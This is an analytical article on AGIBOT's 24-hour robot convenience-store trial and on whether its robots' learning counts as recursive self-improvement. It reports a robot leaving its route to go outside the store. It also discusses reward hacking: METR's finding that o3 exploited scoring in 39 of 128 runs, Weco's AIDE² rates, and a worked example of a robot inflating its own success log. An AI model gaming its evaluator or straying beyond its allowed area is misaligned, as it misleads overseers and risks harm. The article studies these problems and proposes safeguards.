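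It is also unclear what a restocking patrol involves. Juanwang may have filled an empty row each time, or only driven past full shelves. The totals are a better measure of how busy the robots were than of how useful they were. Juanwang averaged a patrol every five minutes but failed the assessment for lack of initiative, while Dingjiang passed with the lowest count.

The total of 1,730 completed tasks leaves out how long customers waited and, more importantly, how many attempts failed. The success rate would be 96% if the robots made 1,800 attempts, but 69% if they made 2,500. A reporter from 界面新闻 who was in the store found the robots much slower than skilled employees and much worse at handling special situations.

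A count of completed tasks also leaves out damage. 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026) reports that a well-known chain once tried a robot for night-time sales. The project failed partly because the robot kept dropping and breaking glass bottles wet with condensation, though its count of safe deliveries could still have looked respectable.

### Dropped corn and a trip outside

Several of the faults involved food. According to 凤凰网's *第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (2026), Dingjiang tore the skin of a bun and dropped a corn cob. 东方财富网 reports that a robot also dropped a sponge cake because it used the wrong force, then adjusted its gripper and tried again.

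Kashao had trouble with the ordering system, which failed to update order statuses during a mealtime rush. A fault like this could make Genie Master send a robot to prepare a coffee that the customer already has.

Lengjie mistook the wood grain of a table for a coffee stain and wiped it repeatedly. 凤凰网 writes that the robot nearly threw away food that a customer had put down, while 新智元 writes that it did. During the night it came across a full rubbish bin, left its route and went out of the store, apparently to look for another bin. Better vision might have prevented the first two mistakes. In the third, the robot had a sensible idea but didn't consider where it was allowed to go, which is also a safety concern.

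Reports conflict on whether Juanwang, the restocking robot, filled gaps on the shelves without being told. On the first evening, 紫牛新闻 wrote that it noticed gaps and filled them without a reminder. 凤凰网 later wrote that it waited for instructions. Juanwang may have done both at different times, but the final verdict covers the whole trial and supports the later account.

Huobao had a similar weakness. Technicians told 新智元 that they gave it a timed patrol after catching it slacking. People noticed this problem and programmed the fix, which is the kind of work Genie Master is supposed to take over. 东方财富网 reports that the trial did not allow manual debugging on site, so the technicians presumably added the timer beforehand.

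### Who decided which robots passed

Ahao received the best customer ratings. Huobao coped with surges in orders and sudden cancellations, and Kashao's work was consistent. Gasgoo reports that Dingjiang met the overall standard but still needed to be more stable.

The sources describe the standard differently. Gasgoo calls it the store's own. 机器之心 writes that it followed a real shop's requirements and covered time on duty, work completed, customer ratings, task success, response time and the handling of unexpected events. According to 新智元, the livestream's host played the head of human resources and judged the robots on time on duty, the number of services, performance across the four shifts and customer approval.

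AGIBOT organised the trial and very probably set the criteria, since none of these accounts identifies an outside assessor. The accounts also don't give the pass mark or how the criteria were weighted. AGIBOT failed two of its own robots, which makes its verdict more believable than six passes would have been, but outsiders can't check how close any of the six came to the pass mark.

### The measurements Ren named

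According to Gasgoo, Ren Guanghui said the team tracked eight metrics: task success rate, first-attempt success rate, response time, end-to-end latency, qualified deliveries per unit of time, frequency of human takeover, recovery time after anomalies, and system availability. The coverage of the trial gives no values for any of them.

The difference between the first two would be especially useful. If a robot picks up a sponge cake successfully 70% of the time and can retry once after a failure, it eventually succeeds in 91% of cases (1 − 0.3²), assuming the attempts are independent. But the higher figure doesn't account for cakes that the robot drops and someone has to throw away.

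AGIBOT has published such figures before. After a six-day livestream from the Longcheer tablet factory in June, AGIBOT (2026) reported 64,828 tasks, more than 64 hours of operation and a success rate of 99.99%. Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* reports that one fault briefly lowered the rate to about 99.96%, and that the robot switched stations and resumed work after about two minutes. Takeovers and recovery times are no harder to count in a shop than at a test station, although success is harder to define.

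The most important unknown is how much people helped the robots. Łysoń asked how much of the work was independent. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) notes that it is unknown whether individual robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human assistance. During the trial, Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026) cautioned that a livestream can't establish that each robot works without interruption or help.

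None of these outlets reports seeing a person take control of a robot, and 东方财富网 says nobody was present during the night shift. But a camera in the shop wouldn't show a remote operator. The outlets also don't explain how Lengjie got back inside. It may have returned on its own, or someone may have fetched it. A log of takeovers would show whether anyone intervened.

### Worken, a measure of robot work

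Four days before the trial, AGIBOT had proposed a single measure for this kind of work. Its co-founder Peng Zhihui introduced Worken on 29 October as a successor to horsepower, the kilowatt-hour and the token, the unit in which language models process text. According to 温 (2026), in *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken*, the formula is

W = N × T × E

where N is the number of active robots, T is the time they work autonomously and E is the output efficiency ratio. Koetsier (2026), in *World’s Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot Work*, explains that E compares the robot with a benchmark, such as the amount of work an average person might do. One Worken would then be roughly one hour of a person's work.

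According to 东方财富网, Worken in the store measures how many qualified deliveries the robots make and how long they work autonomously to make them. The article gives no Worken figure for the trial, and outsiders can't calculate one because neither the robots' autonomous hours nor E is public. If all six robots had worked the full 24 hours without help, W would be 144 × E.

The result would also depend heavily on how AGIBOT defines E. Suppose E is the robot's hourly output divided by a human's, and a human barista can make 30 coffees an hour. Kashao made 147 in 24 hours, or about 6.1 an hour, so E is 0.20 and the robot scores 4.9 Worken. The robot's hours cancel out under this definition, so W is the number of hours the barista would have needed to make the same coffees.

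If AGIBOT instead measures E only while the robot is making a coffee, and the robot works at half the barista's speed, E is 0.5. The same shift then earns 12 Worken, because time spent waiting for customers counts as work. A shop owner comparing two robots would need to know how each company measured E.

T has problems too. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, warns that the total time a robot is switched on often hides interventions, resets and pauses for overheating. He expects the human benchmark to be the contentious part, because people adapt to unfamiliar packaging while a robot's efficiency ratio depends on a narrow definition of the task. He still prefers Worken to counting shipped robots, which seems right, since a robot sitting idle in a warehouse counts as a shipment but adds nothing to Worken. AGIBOT calls Worken a "proposed framework",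 so it can still fix the definitions.

### Whether the trial measured learning

According to Gasgoo, AGIBOT claims the trial was the industry's first validation of Physical RSI in a real business. A notice that 东方财富网 carried on the first morning gave the more modest aim of testing continuous operation and autonomous service. The published results fit the modest aim much better, because they don't compare early and late hours and none of the reported pass criteria was based on improvement.

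Comparing early hours with late ones wouldn't have shown much about whether the robots learned. Each of the four shifts happened only once, so a difference between breakfast and lunch could have come from the customers and orders instead of learning. A robot could also have performed worse as its joints warmed up or the shelves became untidy, which might have hidden a real improvement.

The trial was also too short for AGIBOT's learning methods. With one review a day, the robots could have benefited from at most one set of new notes, and retraining the action policy takes even longer. Viewers could see a robot recover within a task, as one did after dropping the sponge cake, but they would have needed to watch it handle the next few dozen cakes to find out whether it had learned anything from the drop.

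Ren seems to want a stricter test himself. He told Jiemian News that he hopes to see the robots produce more qualified output and lose less time to retries, takeovers and recovery, given the same tasks and service standards. He also wants improvements to hold up in independent evaluations without making the robots worse at what they could already do.

AGIBOT could use the November trial as the baseline for such a test if it kept the logs. It would run the same store for another 24 hours some weeks later, repeat the cola, gum and shaken-container tests many times, and publish Ren's eight measurements for both dates. Juanwang and Lengjie would be the most interesting robots to watch, if nobody had given them a timer or a fence since the first trial.

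## What other teams' experiments show about learning from robot experience

AGIBOT has not said how much its store robot practiced between its first-day score and its later one. Other teams have published experiments that report the amount of practice, and four of them cover both of AGIBOT's routes, retraining and memory. None used a G2 or took place in a shop, so they can only show whether a gain as large as AGIBOT's is plausible.

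Gains are hard to compare when robots start from different success rates. A robot that succeeds 92% of the time can gain at most eight points, while the G2 started at 28.6% and gained 57 points. The share of failures eliminated is a fairer measure, and for the G2 in the store it was 80%.

### Learning which movements were better than usual

In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence published RECAP, a training method that AGIBOT's researchers later used as a baseline on their own fleets. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) tested it on stationary two-armed robots that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. The robots assembling boxes practised at the factory that used them, so they were learning after deployment.

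The robot first attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. An operator can also take over to correct a mistake. The researchers then train a second network, the value function, to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is finished. There are 50 steps in a second. Situations that tend to end in failure get a very low value. The score of a movement, called its advantage, is

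A = V(o₅₀) − V(o₀) − 50

where V is minus the estimated number of remaining steps, o₀ is what the robot observes now and o₅₀ is what it observes one second later. Subtracting 50 accounts for the second that has passed.

Suppose the robot is locking the coffee holder into the espresso machine and the estimated time remaining is 60 seconds. If the estimate falls to 57 seconds one second later, the robot has made three seconds of progress in one second, and A is +100. If the holder slips and the estimate instead rises to 65 seconds, A is −300. The value function learned from human demonstrations and the robot's earlier attempts, so a high A means the movement went better than usual in those recordings.

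Amin and colleagues turn the score into a positive or negative label. They generally set the cut-off so that about 40% of the new practice data counts as positive. Human corrections always count as positive, which assumes that the operator knew what to do. They then train the action policy on all the data, with the label added as a line of text. When the robot goes back to work, the policy always receives the positive label.

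Like AGIBOT's fleet training, this method lets robots learn from the good parts of a failed attempt. It can also mark fumbling as negative in a successful attempt. Robots trained on the same data with two established reinforcement learning methods folded far fewer T-shirts per hour than those trained with this one.

For espresso, the robots made 414 attempts on their own and 429 with human corrections, followed by one round of training. Compared with the same model before it practised, failures fell by about half and the number of successful coffees per hour more than doubled. This is a demanding comparison because the model had already learned from demonstrations of the task. The 843 attempts would take nearly six days at the pace of Kashao, the coffee robot in AGIBOT's public trial.

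The T-shirt experiment is closer to AGIBOT's claim because the robots practised without corrections. Four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of shirts per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. But the policy was already quite reliable before the practice, so most of the improvement was in speed.

Another test targeted a single mistake, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This test is the best parallel to the hidden shelf hook, where one recurring fault also caused repeated failures. The paper is inconsistent about human help, because the main text describes learning without any intervention data while the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same test.

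Box assembly improved less steadily. Each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 with it. The first round raised the success rate but lowered the number of boxes per hour. After the second round, the robots produced twice as many boxes per hour as at the start. AGIBOT's Policy RSI probably had time for about one round during the five days in the store, which may not be enough for a long task.

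### Practising only the hardest few seconds

Physical Intelligence had a faster method by April 2026. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, freeze the large model and train a small network that adjusts its movements during the most difficult part of a task, usually 5 to 20 seconds long. The small network receives a compressed summary of what the large model has computed from the camera images, so it doesn't have to learn to see from scratch. Its training minimises

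−Q(x, a) + β · ‖a − ã‖²

where x is the summary together with the position of the arms, ã is the movement the large model proposes, a is the adjusted movement and Q is a learned score for how well it will turn out. The second term penalises large departures from the proposal, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without this term, performance on the researchers' Ethernet task dropped more than after any other change they tried.

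The robots practised driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. They made 400 to 1,000 attempts at each task, which took 15 minutes to five hours of actual movement. Success at the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, so failures fell by more than half. Of the results in these experiments, this one is the most similar to AGIBOT's rise from a low starting point.

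The large model was already reliable on the Ethernet task, and practice made it faster. After training, half of its attempts got through the difficult part faster than the fastest human demonstration. The robot had learned to press the plug against the port and wiggle it, which no operator had shown it. A robot is unlikely to discover such a movement through written notes, which is a good reason to have Policy RSI as well as Harness RSI.

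People recorded one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task, judged every attempt, took over when they thought it useful, and chose when to switch from the large model to the small network, though the large model can later learn to make the switch itself. Resets and other overhead took most of the time. In the Ethernet experiment, five minutes of practice data took about 40 minutes of work to collect. At that ratio, a quiet hour in a shop would yield seven or eight minutes of practice on the difficult part.

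### Changing the memory and leaving the weights alone

Harness RSI doesn't retrain anything, so the closest tests of it are experiments that keep the model's weights fixed. *Retrieve-then-Steer* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a memory of its own successful movements.

After each attempt, a separate network called VLAC estimates how far the task progressed. If the estimate never gets high enough, the software discards the attempt. Otherwise it stores the movements up to the point of greatest progress, which leaves out any later mistakes. When the robot next sees a similar scene, the software looks up the movements that worked there, drops any that don't fit with the rest, and averages the others into a suggestion m.

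The policy normally generates a movement by starting from random noise ε and refining it in steps. With the memory, it starts from

x = (1 − s) · m + s · ε

where s is between 0 and 1. If the remembered scenes match well and the remembered movements agree, s is small and the policy starts close to what worked before. If nothing matches, s is 1 and the policy behaves as it did without the memory.

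Zhao and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-10, ten simulated tasks with several stages each, such as putting a mug in a microwave. The policy attempted each task 50 times, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The memory raised the average success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 from 92.4% to 94.4%, and the older π0's from 81.6% to 84.4%. π0.5 failed about 26% less often and π0 about 15% less often. Zhao and colleagues also report improvements on physical two-armed robots.

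Some of the gain may come from something other than memory. Another method, which steers the choice of movements but keeps no record of earlier attempts, raised π0 to 83.8%, 0.6 points below the result with memory. With memory, π0 improved on five tasks but got worse on four.

Nobody had to label successes, which is progress towards learning without people. The policy still needed demonstrations before it started, and VLAC needed one recorded success per task as a reference. The robot also has to succeed sometimes on its own, because otherwise its memory stays empty and its behavior doesn't change.

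AGIBOT's notes can probably do more than these results suggest. Zhao and colleagues' memory stores movements, so it could not have stored an instruction to hold the robot's left wrist camera up to the shelf hook. A change of procedure like that can make a task that nearly always fails work nearly every time, which a better starting point for the same movement rarely does.

Several newer systems do revise procedures. *Self-Evolving Embodied Agents via Skill-Harness Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its skills and the code that supplies context to its model after trying both out in the target environment. Its developers call the result a competitive alternative to fine-tuning. In a cleaner experiment, *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) keeps the tools, code and weights fixed and changes only the stored experience, so any improvement in the agent must come from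 that experience.

EmbodiedRSI is a system that keeps competing explanations of a failure and chooses physical experiments to decide between them. The same approach could test whether the close-up fixed the problem with the shelf hook. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) cites a 71.3% success rate for EmbodiedRSI on a physical robot, but this is the final rate, and without the starting rate it doesn't show how much the robot improved.

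These systems have the same limit as Harness RSI. According to *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026), new physical abilities still need data collection, retraining and checks on the particular robot.

### Self-monitoring and self-improvement in one model

*ACE-Brain-0.5* describes self-monitoring and self-improvement as functions of a robot's model. Its external memory resembles Harness RSI, but the gain it reports as self-improvement came from retraining.

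One team trained a policy on demonstrations of a simulated robot following spoken-style directions through buildings, then let it navigate on its own. When an oracle, a program with access to the correct route, detected signs of trouble such as moving away from the goal or stopping too early, it took over and completed the route. The team added these corrected routes to the demonstrations and trained the policy again. In buildings new to the policy, success rose from 48.6% to 57.4% on one benchmark and from 53.3% to 63.8% on another, which reduced failures by 17% and 22%, respectively.

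A shop has no such oracle, so the experiment is weak evidence about learning without help. The tests of self-monitoring are more relevant to AGIBOT, because Genie Master also has to judge whether a task is going well. The developers had several models estimate progress in recordings of robots at work, then added successful recordings played backwards. A model that ignores the order of the images could mistake a robot taking goods off a hook for one hanging them up.

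When the developers included the reversed recordings, the correlation between estimated and true progress fell from 0.73 to 0.28 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.94 to 0.80 for ACE-Brain-0.5. VLAC-8B, a version of the network that selects successes for Zhao and colleagues' memory, had a correlation of only 0.16 on the ordinary recordings. It may do better with the reference video that Zhao and colleagues supply. If it doesn't, some failures were probably stored in the memory as successes, which could be one reason the gains were small.

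### New places and old skills

The navigation policy improved in unfamiliar buildings. The evidence that physical robots improve in unfamiliar settings is weaker. Amin and colleagues ran their laundry policy for over two hours in a new home, where it folded unfamiliar items without interruption. But they measured the gain for varied laundry on button-up shirts, a type of clothing the robot had practised on. Varied laundry was also the only task on which the final success rate stayed below about 90%.

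The screw result also has a narrower scope because Xu and colleagues measured it only on the difficult part of the task, with the robot already in position. When the robot had to do the whole task, which is more like a workflow in a shop, success rates were lower because mistakes in grasping and lifting carried over. Practice still improved success by 40% on the screw task and 60% on the zip tie task, though it's unclear from the text whether these are relative increases or percentage points.

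AGIBOT could borrow a better test of transfer from *EmbodiedEvo* (2026). In that system, an agent practises on one scene, with as many resets as it needs, and writes down skills and lessons. The researchers then freeze these skills and lessons, and a fresh agent uses them on unseen scenes, where it can't reset anything or add new lessons. For AGIBOT, this would mean loading the notes from the Shanghai store into a G2 in a different shop and comparing it with a G2 without notes.

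A robot that learns new skills can lose old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This happened with ACE-Brain-0.5, even though its developers had designed the training to stop one skill from interfering with another. It did better than its predecessor on 14 of 18 tests of spatial perception and grounding, but worse on all six driving tests, by about seven points on average. Its score on one driving test fell from 58.8 to 44.7.

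Robots that handle objects also forget earlier tasks when they are trained on new ones. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when researchers fine-tuned a model on one set of real-robot demonstrations after another. Mixing recordings of earlier tasks into the new training greatly reduced the forgetting. According to *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026), experiments with language models suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. AGIBOT has not disclosed which method it uses for Policy RSI, and the choice could affect how much its robots forget.

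*ExpReS-VLA* (2025) claims that its combination of a frozen vision encoder and a store of compressed past experience makes forgetting "architecturally impossible". That seems too strong, because freezing the encoder protects what the robot has learned to see, but the parts that turn images into movements still change. The method also needs people to label successes on physical robots.

Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence mostly avoid the problem by starting each round of training from the original pre-trained model and producing a separate specialist for each task. It doesn't matter if a coffee-making specialist forgets how to fold shirts, but a G2 in a shop has to pack food, fetch goods and restock on the same day. Xu and colleagues' frozen model may suit a shop better, since practice with one hook can't damage its other skills, but the robot then has to recognise when to use each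 small network.

### How the store result compares

The table sets the clearest result from each experiment beside AGIBOT's.

| Study | Setting | Attempts | Comparison group | Human help | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amin and colleagues | Physical robots making espresso | 843, in one round | Same model before practice | Demonstrations, success labels, corrections, resets | Failures roughly halved; coffees per hour more than doubled |
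| Xu and colleagues | Physical robots driving a screw, difficult part only | 400–1,000 per task | Large model without the small network | Demonstrations, success labels, optional corrections, handover, resets | 20% to 65%; 56% of failures removed |
| Zhao and colleagues | Ten simulated tasks, fixed weights | 50 per task, three seeds | Same π0.5 model without memory | Demonstrations and one reference video per task; no success labels | 92.4% to 94.4%; 26% of failures removed |
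| *ACE-Brain-0.5* | Simulated navigation in unseen buildings | Not given with the result | Same training without corrected routes | Demonstrations; a program supplied the corrections | 48.6% to 57.4%; 17% of failures removed |
| AGIBOT's store report | Packing, fetching and restocking in a shop | Not published | The robot's own first day | None for demonstrations or debugging, according to AGIBOT; other help not published | 28.6% to 85.7%; 80% of failures removed |

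The screw task shows that a large gain from a low starting point is possible. But AGIBOT reports a larger percentage reduction in failures than any other experiment in the table, and reports it for whole workflows with less human help.

Xu and colleagues' numbers also give reason to doubt that retraining produced most of the gain in five days. If packing, fetching and restocking each needed 400 attempts, the low end of their range, and each attempt took two minutes including the reset, the robot would have needed 40 hours of practice, or eight hours a day on top of its work for customers.

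The notes could have worked faster, but the measured gains from memory alone are much smaller than the store robot's. Removing 26% of the failures would have raised its success rate from 28.6% to about 47%. To reach 85.7%, the notes would have had to correct a few faults that caused most of the first day's failures, such as a hidden hook that made every restocking job fail. That is quite possible in a newly installed system.

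The claim about human help has the weakest support from other work. Zhao and colleagues used no success labels, and the T-shirt robots learned without corrections. AGIBOT's own *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes its 96-robot training method, also reports learning without additional expert demonstrations of the right action. But none of the four experiments in the table eliminated all three of labels, corrections and human resets on physical robots.

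AGIBOT could make its result much easier to believe by listing each failure from the first day, its cause, and the note that fixed it. If the robot attempted only seven workflows a day, the list would have five entries.

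## Whether this is self-improvement, and who checks the robot's judgement

AGIBOT calls learning in the store Physical RSI, for recursive self-improvement, a name based on a much older idea about AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors, which could then do the same. Whether the name fits a G2 that has learned to hang goods on a hook depends mostly on what "recursive" means.

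### AGIBOT's case for the term

According to 网易, AGIBOT argues that if engineers have to deal with each failure, their work grows with the number of shops and tasks. The company therefore wants robots to find and solve problems themselves, which should shorten the time between a customer requesting a new skill and the robot mastering it.

On this account, Genie Master counts as self-improvement because the robot goes through the whole loop. It finds a weakness, practises in quiet hours, judges the result, keeps what worked and returns to work, where it finds the next weakness. It also does this in a working shop, on what IT之家 calls several complex and delicate tasks.

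The best part of this case is that it happened in a real shop. Researchers usually choose the faults their robots practise on, but here the fault was a price label over a shelf hook, and presumably nobody put it there to test the G2.

### What "recursive" adds

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks from AI, defines improvement as recursive if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Under this definition, the AI doesn't have to rewrite its own code, and people can take part in the loop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also gives the "self" in self-improvement a purely structural meaning. These definitions therefore don't rule out AGIBOT's term just because Harness RSI leaves the weights unchanged or engineers help prepare the data for Policy RSI.

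The more serious objection is that a robot can get better at hanging goods without getting better at learning. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) separates the two using a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed method and eventually reaches diminishing returns, while strong RSI improves the ability to improve. The paper finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached strong RSI. AGIBOT could defend its label under the weak definition, but most readers will probably assume it means the strong one.

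Several people in the industry are more cautious about calling this recursive self-improvement (RSI). 物理Ai社 interviewed executives at four robotics companies, including AGIBOT, and concluded that most of the results so far are self-improvement, but that evidence of recursion is still lacking. One of the executives, Chen Yingcong of the home-robot company 诺因智能, compared the difference between self-improvement and RSI to the difference between speed and acceleration. Even *Embodied RSI范式突破机器人零样本泛化瓶颈* (2026), a promotional article from 机器之心 for a rival system called Recursia, states at the start that the RSI moment for robots is still far off.

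The start-up Simate calls its approach "weak RSI" (recursive self-improvement). According to 上海模速空间大模型创新生态社区's *超越GPT-6 Astra登顶RoboDojo，成立3个月的Simate让机器人学会「设计下一个自己」* (2026), researchers set the goals and safety limits, and agents then modify and test robot models. The agents have also made training faster, which helps with later improvements in a small but real way by shortening the experiments.

The G2 might do something similar. A note such as "check the camera view before blaming the arm" would make future faults quicker to diagnose. But the kinds of notes AGIBOT lists cover doing tasks, checking them, recovering and cooperating, not how to diagnose faults or practise. A robot with a more reliable policy would also record more successful attempts for retraining, though this effect shrinks as failures become rarer.

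Physical work limits the acceleration. The robot company 自变量 told 物理Ai社 that acceleration is not unlimited, and that it prefers to compare the process to compound interest, where each round of real-world experience makes the next round of learning a little more effective.

### How to measure it

*最先跑通具身智能RSI的，未必是模型最强的公司* (陈宥文, 2026) explains the necessary test with three versions of a system, A₀, A₁ and A₂. If A₁ does the task better than A₀, the system has improved. If A₁ also produces A₂ more efficiently than A₀ produced A₁, with about the same resources, the system has become better at improving.

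Weco, an AI company, tried this with software in July 2026. In its AIDE² experiment, an outer agent rewrote an inner research agent over 100 rounds without human intervention and produced seven successively better versions. When Weco put an improved agent in the outer role, it converged in about 20 steps instead of 40, according to Noqta. Weco didn't consider this enough to show that the better researcher was also better at improving agents.

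AGIBOT could save the G2's notes and weights on the first day and again a month later. It could then set up shelf problems that both versions fail at, give each version the same practice time, and count the attempts each needs to reach, say, 80% success. If the later version needs far fewer, its experience has made it a better learner, provided that engineers haven't upgraded Genie Master's diagnostic software during that month.

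A comparison of how well two versions learn from practice should use problems that both fail at. Suppose practice raises the early version's success rate from 20% to 50% and the later version's from 60% to 70%. The later version is much better at the job, but practice removed 38% of the early version's failures and only 25% of the later one's. The later version may learn more slowly, or its remaining failures may be harder to fix.

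The store report doesn't show whether the improvement is recursive. A company needs at least three measurements to show that improvement is speeding up, and AGIBOT has published two. The success rate levelled off at 85.7%, but that isn't evidence against recursion, because any success rate has to flatten as it approaches 100%.

### Xingyan's three levels

星衍智能 (Xingyan), the company behind the Auriga harness, proposes a different way to classify Physical RSI, based on how widely an improvement applies. 机器之心 published the company's scale.

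| Level | What improves | Closest example at AGIBOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1, searching for an answer | The solution to one task, through repeated resets and changes | Quiet-hour practice on one shelf hook |
| L2, adapting within an attempt | The robot's actions during a single attempt, with no reset | Changing the grip after dropping a sponge cake |
| L3, improving the system | Tools, basic controls or skills that many tasks use | A note or retrained policy that helps with tasks the robot hasn't practised |

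Harness RSI doesn't exactly match any one level. The agent found the close-up method while working on a single problem, as at L1, but it kept the method for similar hooks. L3 also requires the system to recognise a problem common to different tasks, improve a shared tool or skill, and test it on new tasks. Harness RSI keeps the existing tool interfaces fixed, but it would come close to L3 if the agent generalised its note to "get a close-up whenever something hides the target" and the broader note also helped with fetching and cleaning.

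Policy RSI has a better chance of reaching L3 because it changes weights that several skills may share. But it could also perfect only one movement on one shelf, which would still be L1 despite the heavier training. To find out, AGIBOT would have to test the retrained policy on tasks that weren't in its new data.

Xingyan competes with AGIBOT and supplied the article, so it is unsurprising that its own product, Auriga, is at the top of the scale. The classification is still useful, but the article doesn't show Auriga improving itself at L3. Auriga topped RoboDojo using one harness that didn't change during the test. This makes it general, but Xingyan's definition of L3 also requires the shared tools to improve with experience. Auriga records its failures for that purpose, which is sensible preparation.

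The scale also doesn't measure whether a robot gets better at improving. A robot could reach L3 by adding one useful tool after another and still take as long to add the tenth as the first.

### When the robot marks its own work

All of these improvements depend on a correct judgement of what worked. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by what the system improves: its behaviour in deployment, its policy, its evaluator or the research process. Harness RSI belongs under behaviour in deployment and Policy RSI under policy. But AGIBOT's daily review can also change the rules for judging a task complete, so Genie Master partly adjusts its own evaluator.

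Suppose the robot tries two ways of hanging bags of sweets, 100 times each. It can leave the bag on the tip of the hook, which is quick, or slide it to the back. The agent judges each attempt from a picture taken just after the gripper opens.

| Method | Looks hung in the picture | Still hanging an hour later | False successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tip of the hook | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Back of the hook | 88 | 85 | 3 |

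The agent prefers the tip because its success rate is higher, at 95% against 88%. Harness RSI turns this preference into a note, and from the next day the robot hangs bags on the tip of every similar hook. When a bag falls, the system may record only a gap on the shelf and create another restocking job. The logged success rate stays at 95%, and the number of completed tasks goes up.

Policy RSI turns the same mistake into training data. If the policy learns by copying successful attempts, 35 of its 95 examples (37%) show the robot letting go of a bag that will fall. If it learns from rewards, those 35 attempts earn the full reward. Either way, the robot becomes more likely to leave bags on the tip, and deleting the note afterwards doesn't undo the training.

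More practice makes this worse. After 100 attempts with each method, the gap between 95% and 88% could still be due to chance, but after 1,000 the agent would be confident in the wrong answer. Tugging gently on the bag, or checking it again an hour later, would help far more. Ren Guanghui's requirement that the system confirm an item is secure suggests that AGIBOT is aware of the problem, but he didn't explain how the robot confirms it.

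### How training exploits a weak judge

The agent's mistake in the sweets example is accidental, but training can also push a system towards whatever its judge fails to notice, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in networks that generate videos of robots at work. The study didn't use physical robots, but much the same problem arises when an AI judge watches a video of a shelf.

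Training the video models with existing automatic judges barely raised the scores and hardly improved the videos. Some videos scored well without showing real success. Blur, shadows or objects could hide the important part, or the robot barely moved and so avoided visible errors. Other videos had simplified backgrounds or showed physically impossible events. A real robot can't do the impossible, but its arm can block the camera, and a policy that happened to do this more often would earn more reward if the judge counted unclear outcomes as successes.

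Li and colleagues built a stricter judge. A model first describes 32 frames of the video without knowing the task, so it is less likely to see what it expects. Separately, it turns the instruction into a list of requirements, which then stays fixed. It compares the two, takes another look at doubtful frames and tracks how objects moved. In simplified form, the score is

R = (0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V) · (0.5 + 0.5P)

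where T measures task completion, P physical plausibility and V image quality. A failed attempt has T = 0, but with perfect plausibility and image quality it would still score 0.30. The researchers therefore added a gate that sets R to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed, or if the video doesn't show enough to justify any credit.

The judge was tested on 60 videos that deserved no reward, 57 of which showed failures and three of which didn't show the outcome. When two language models scored these videos directly, one gave a positive reward to 50 and the other to 57. With the full procedure, the first model wrongly rewarded none and the second wrongly rewarded three. Without the gate, those numbers rose to 48 and 51, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the gate. The full procedure wrongly gave zero to at most one of 20 videos that showed real progress.

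The method probably performs worse than these numbers suggest, because Li and colleagues used the same videos to develop the judge, and software supplied the reference labels. The gate is still a good idea for a shop. If the picture doesn't show whether the bag is secure, the robot shouldn't count that attempt as a success when it learns. Setting the requirements before looking at the result would also be safer than letting the daily review loosen them afterwards.

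Capable agents sometimes find such weaknesses without any training on the task. 陈宥文 cites a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which an early version of OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs, including all 21 runs of one task. Hiding the real score may help. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that reward hacking fell from 63% to 34% in Weco's AIDE² experiment, where the outer agent used a measure that the inner one couldn't see. That rate is still far too high for a system that stocks shelves unsupervised.

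### Which safeguards AGIBOT has described

For robots, the obvious independent judge is a person. 陈宥文 describes a method called Q-Planning, which raised success rates from 40% to 90% on one physical task and from 25% to 80% on another over five rounds of practice. The robots needed no new demonstrations, but people still decided whether each attempt had succeeded. A shop could reduce this work by checking only a random sample of attempts, or by comparing the robot's log with a stock count at closing time. For example, if the log records 95 bags hung and customers have bought 20, a count of 40 on the hooks instead of 75 would show a problem.

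The table applies six safeguards to the bags of sweets.

| Safeguard | What it would do | What AGIBOT has described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent check of success | Find the fallen bags | The agent judges its own practice; no separate judge |
| Fixed limits on force, speed and area | Limit the harm if a bad note makes the robot push too hard | None specific to Genie Master |
| Review of new notes | Ask for evidence that the bags stay up | A daily automatic review; no human or outside reviewer |
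| Quality checks on training data | Remove false successes before retraining | Screening and quality checks for recordings from the 24-hour trial |
| Rollback | Restore the earlier notes and policy | None |
| Staged release | Keep the mistake in one shop | None |

AGIBOT may well use some of the safeguards it hasn't described, since a company with thousands of robots in operation could hardly manage without keeping earlier software versions. But it is asking customers to trust a robot that changes overnight, so they need to know who can undo a change.

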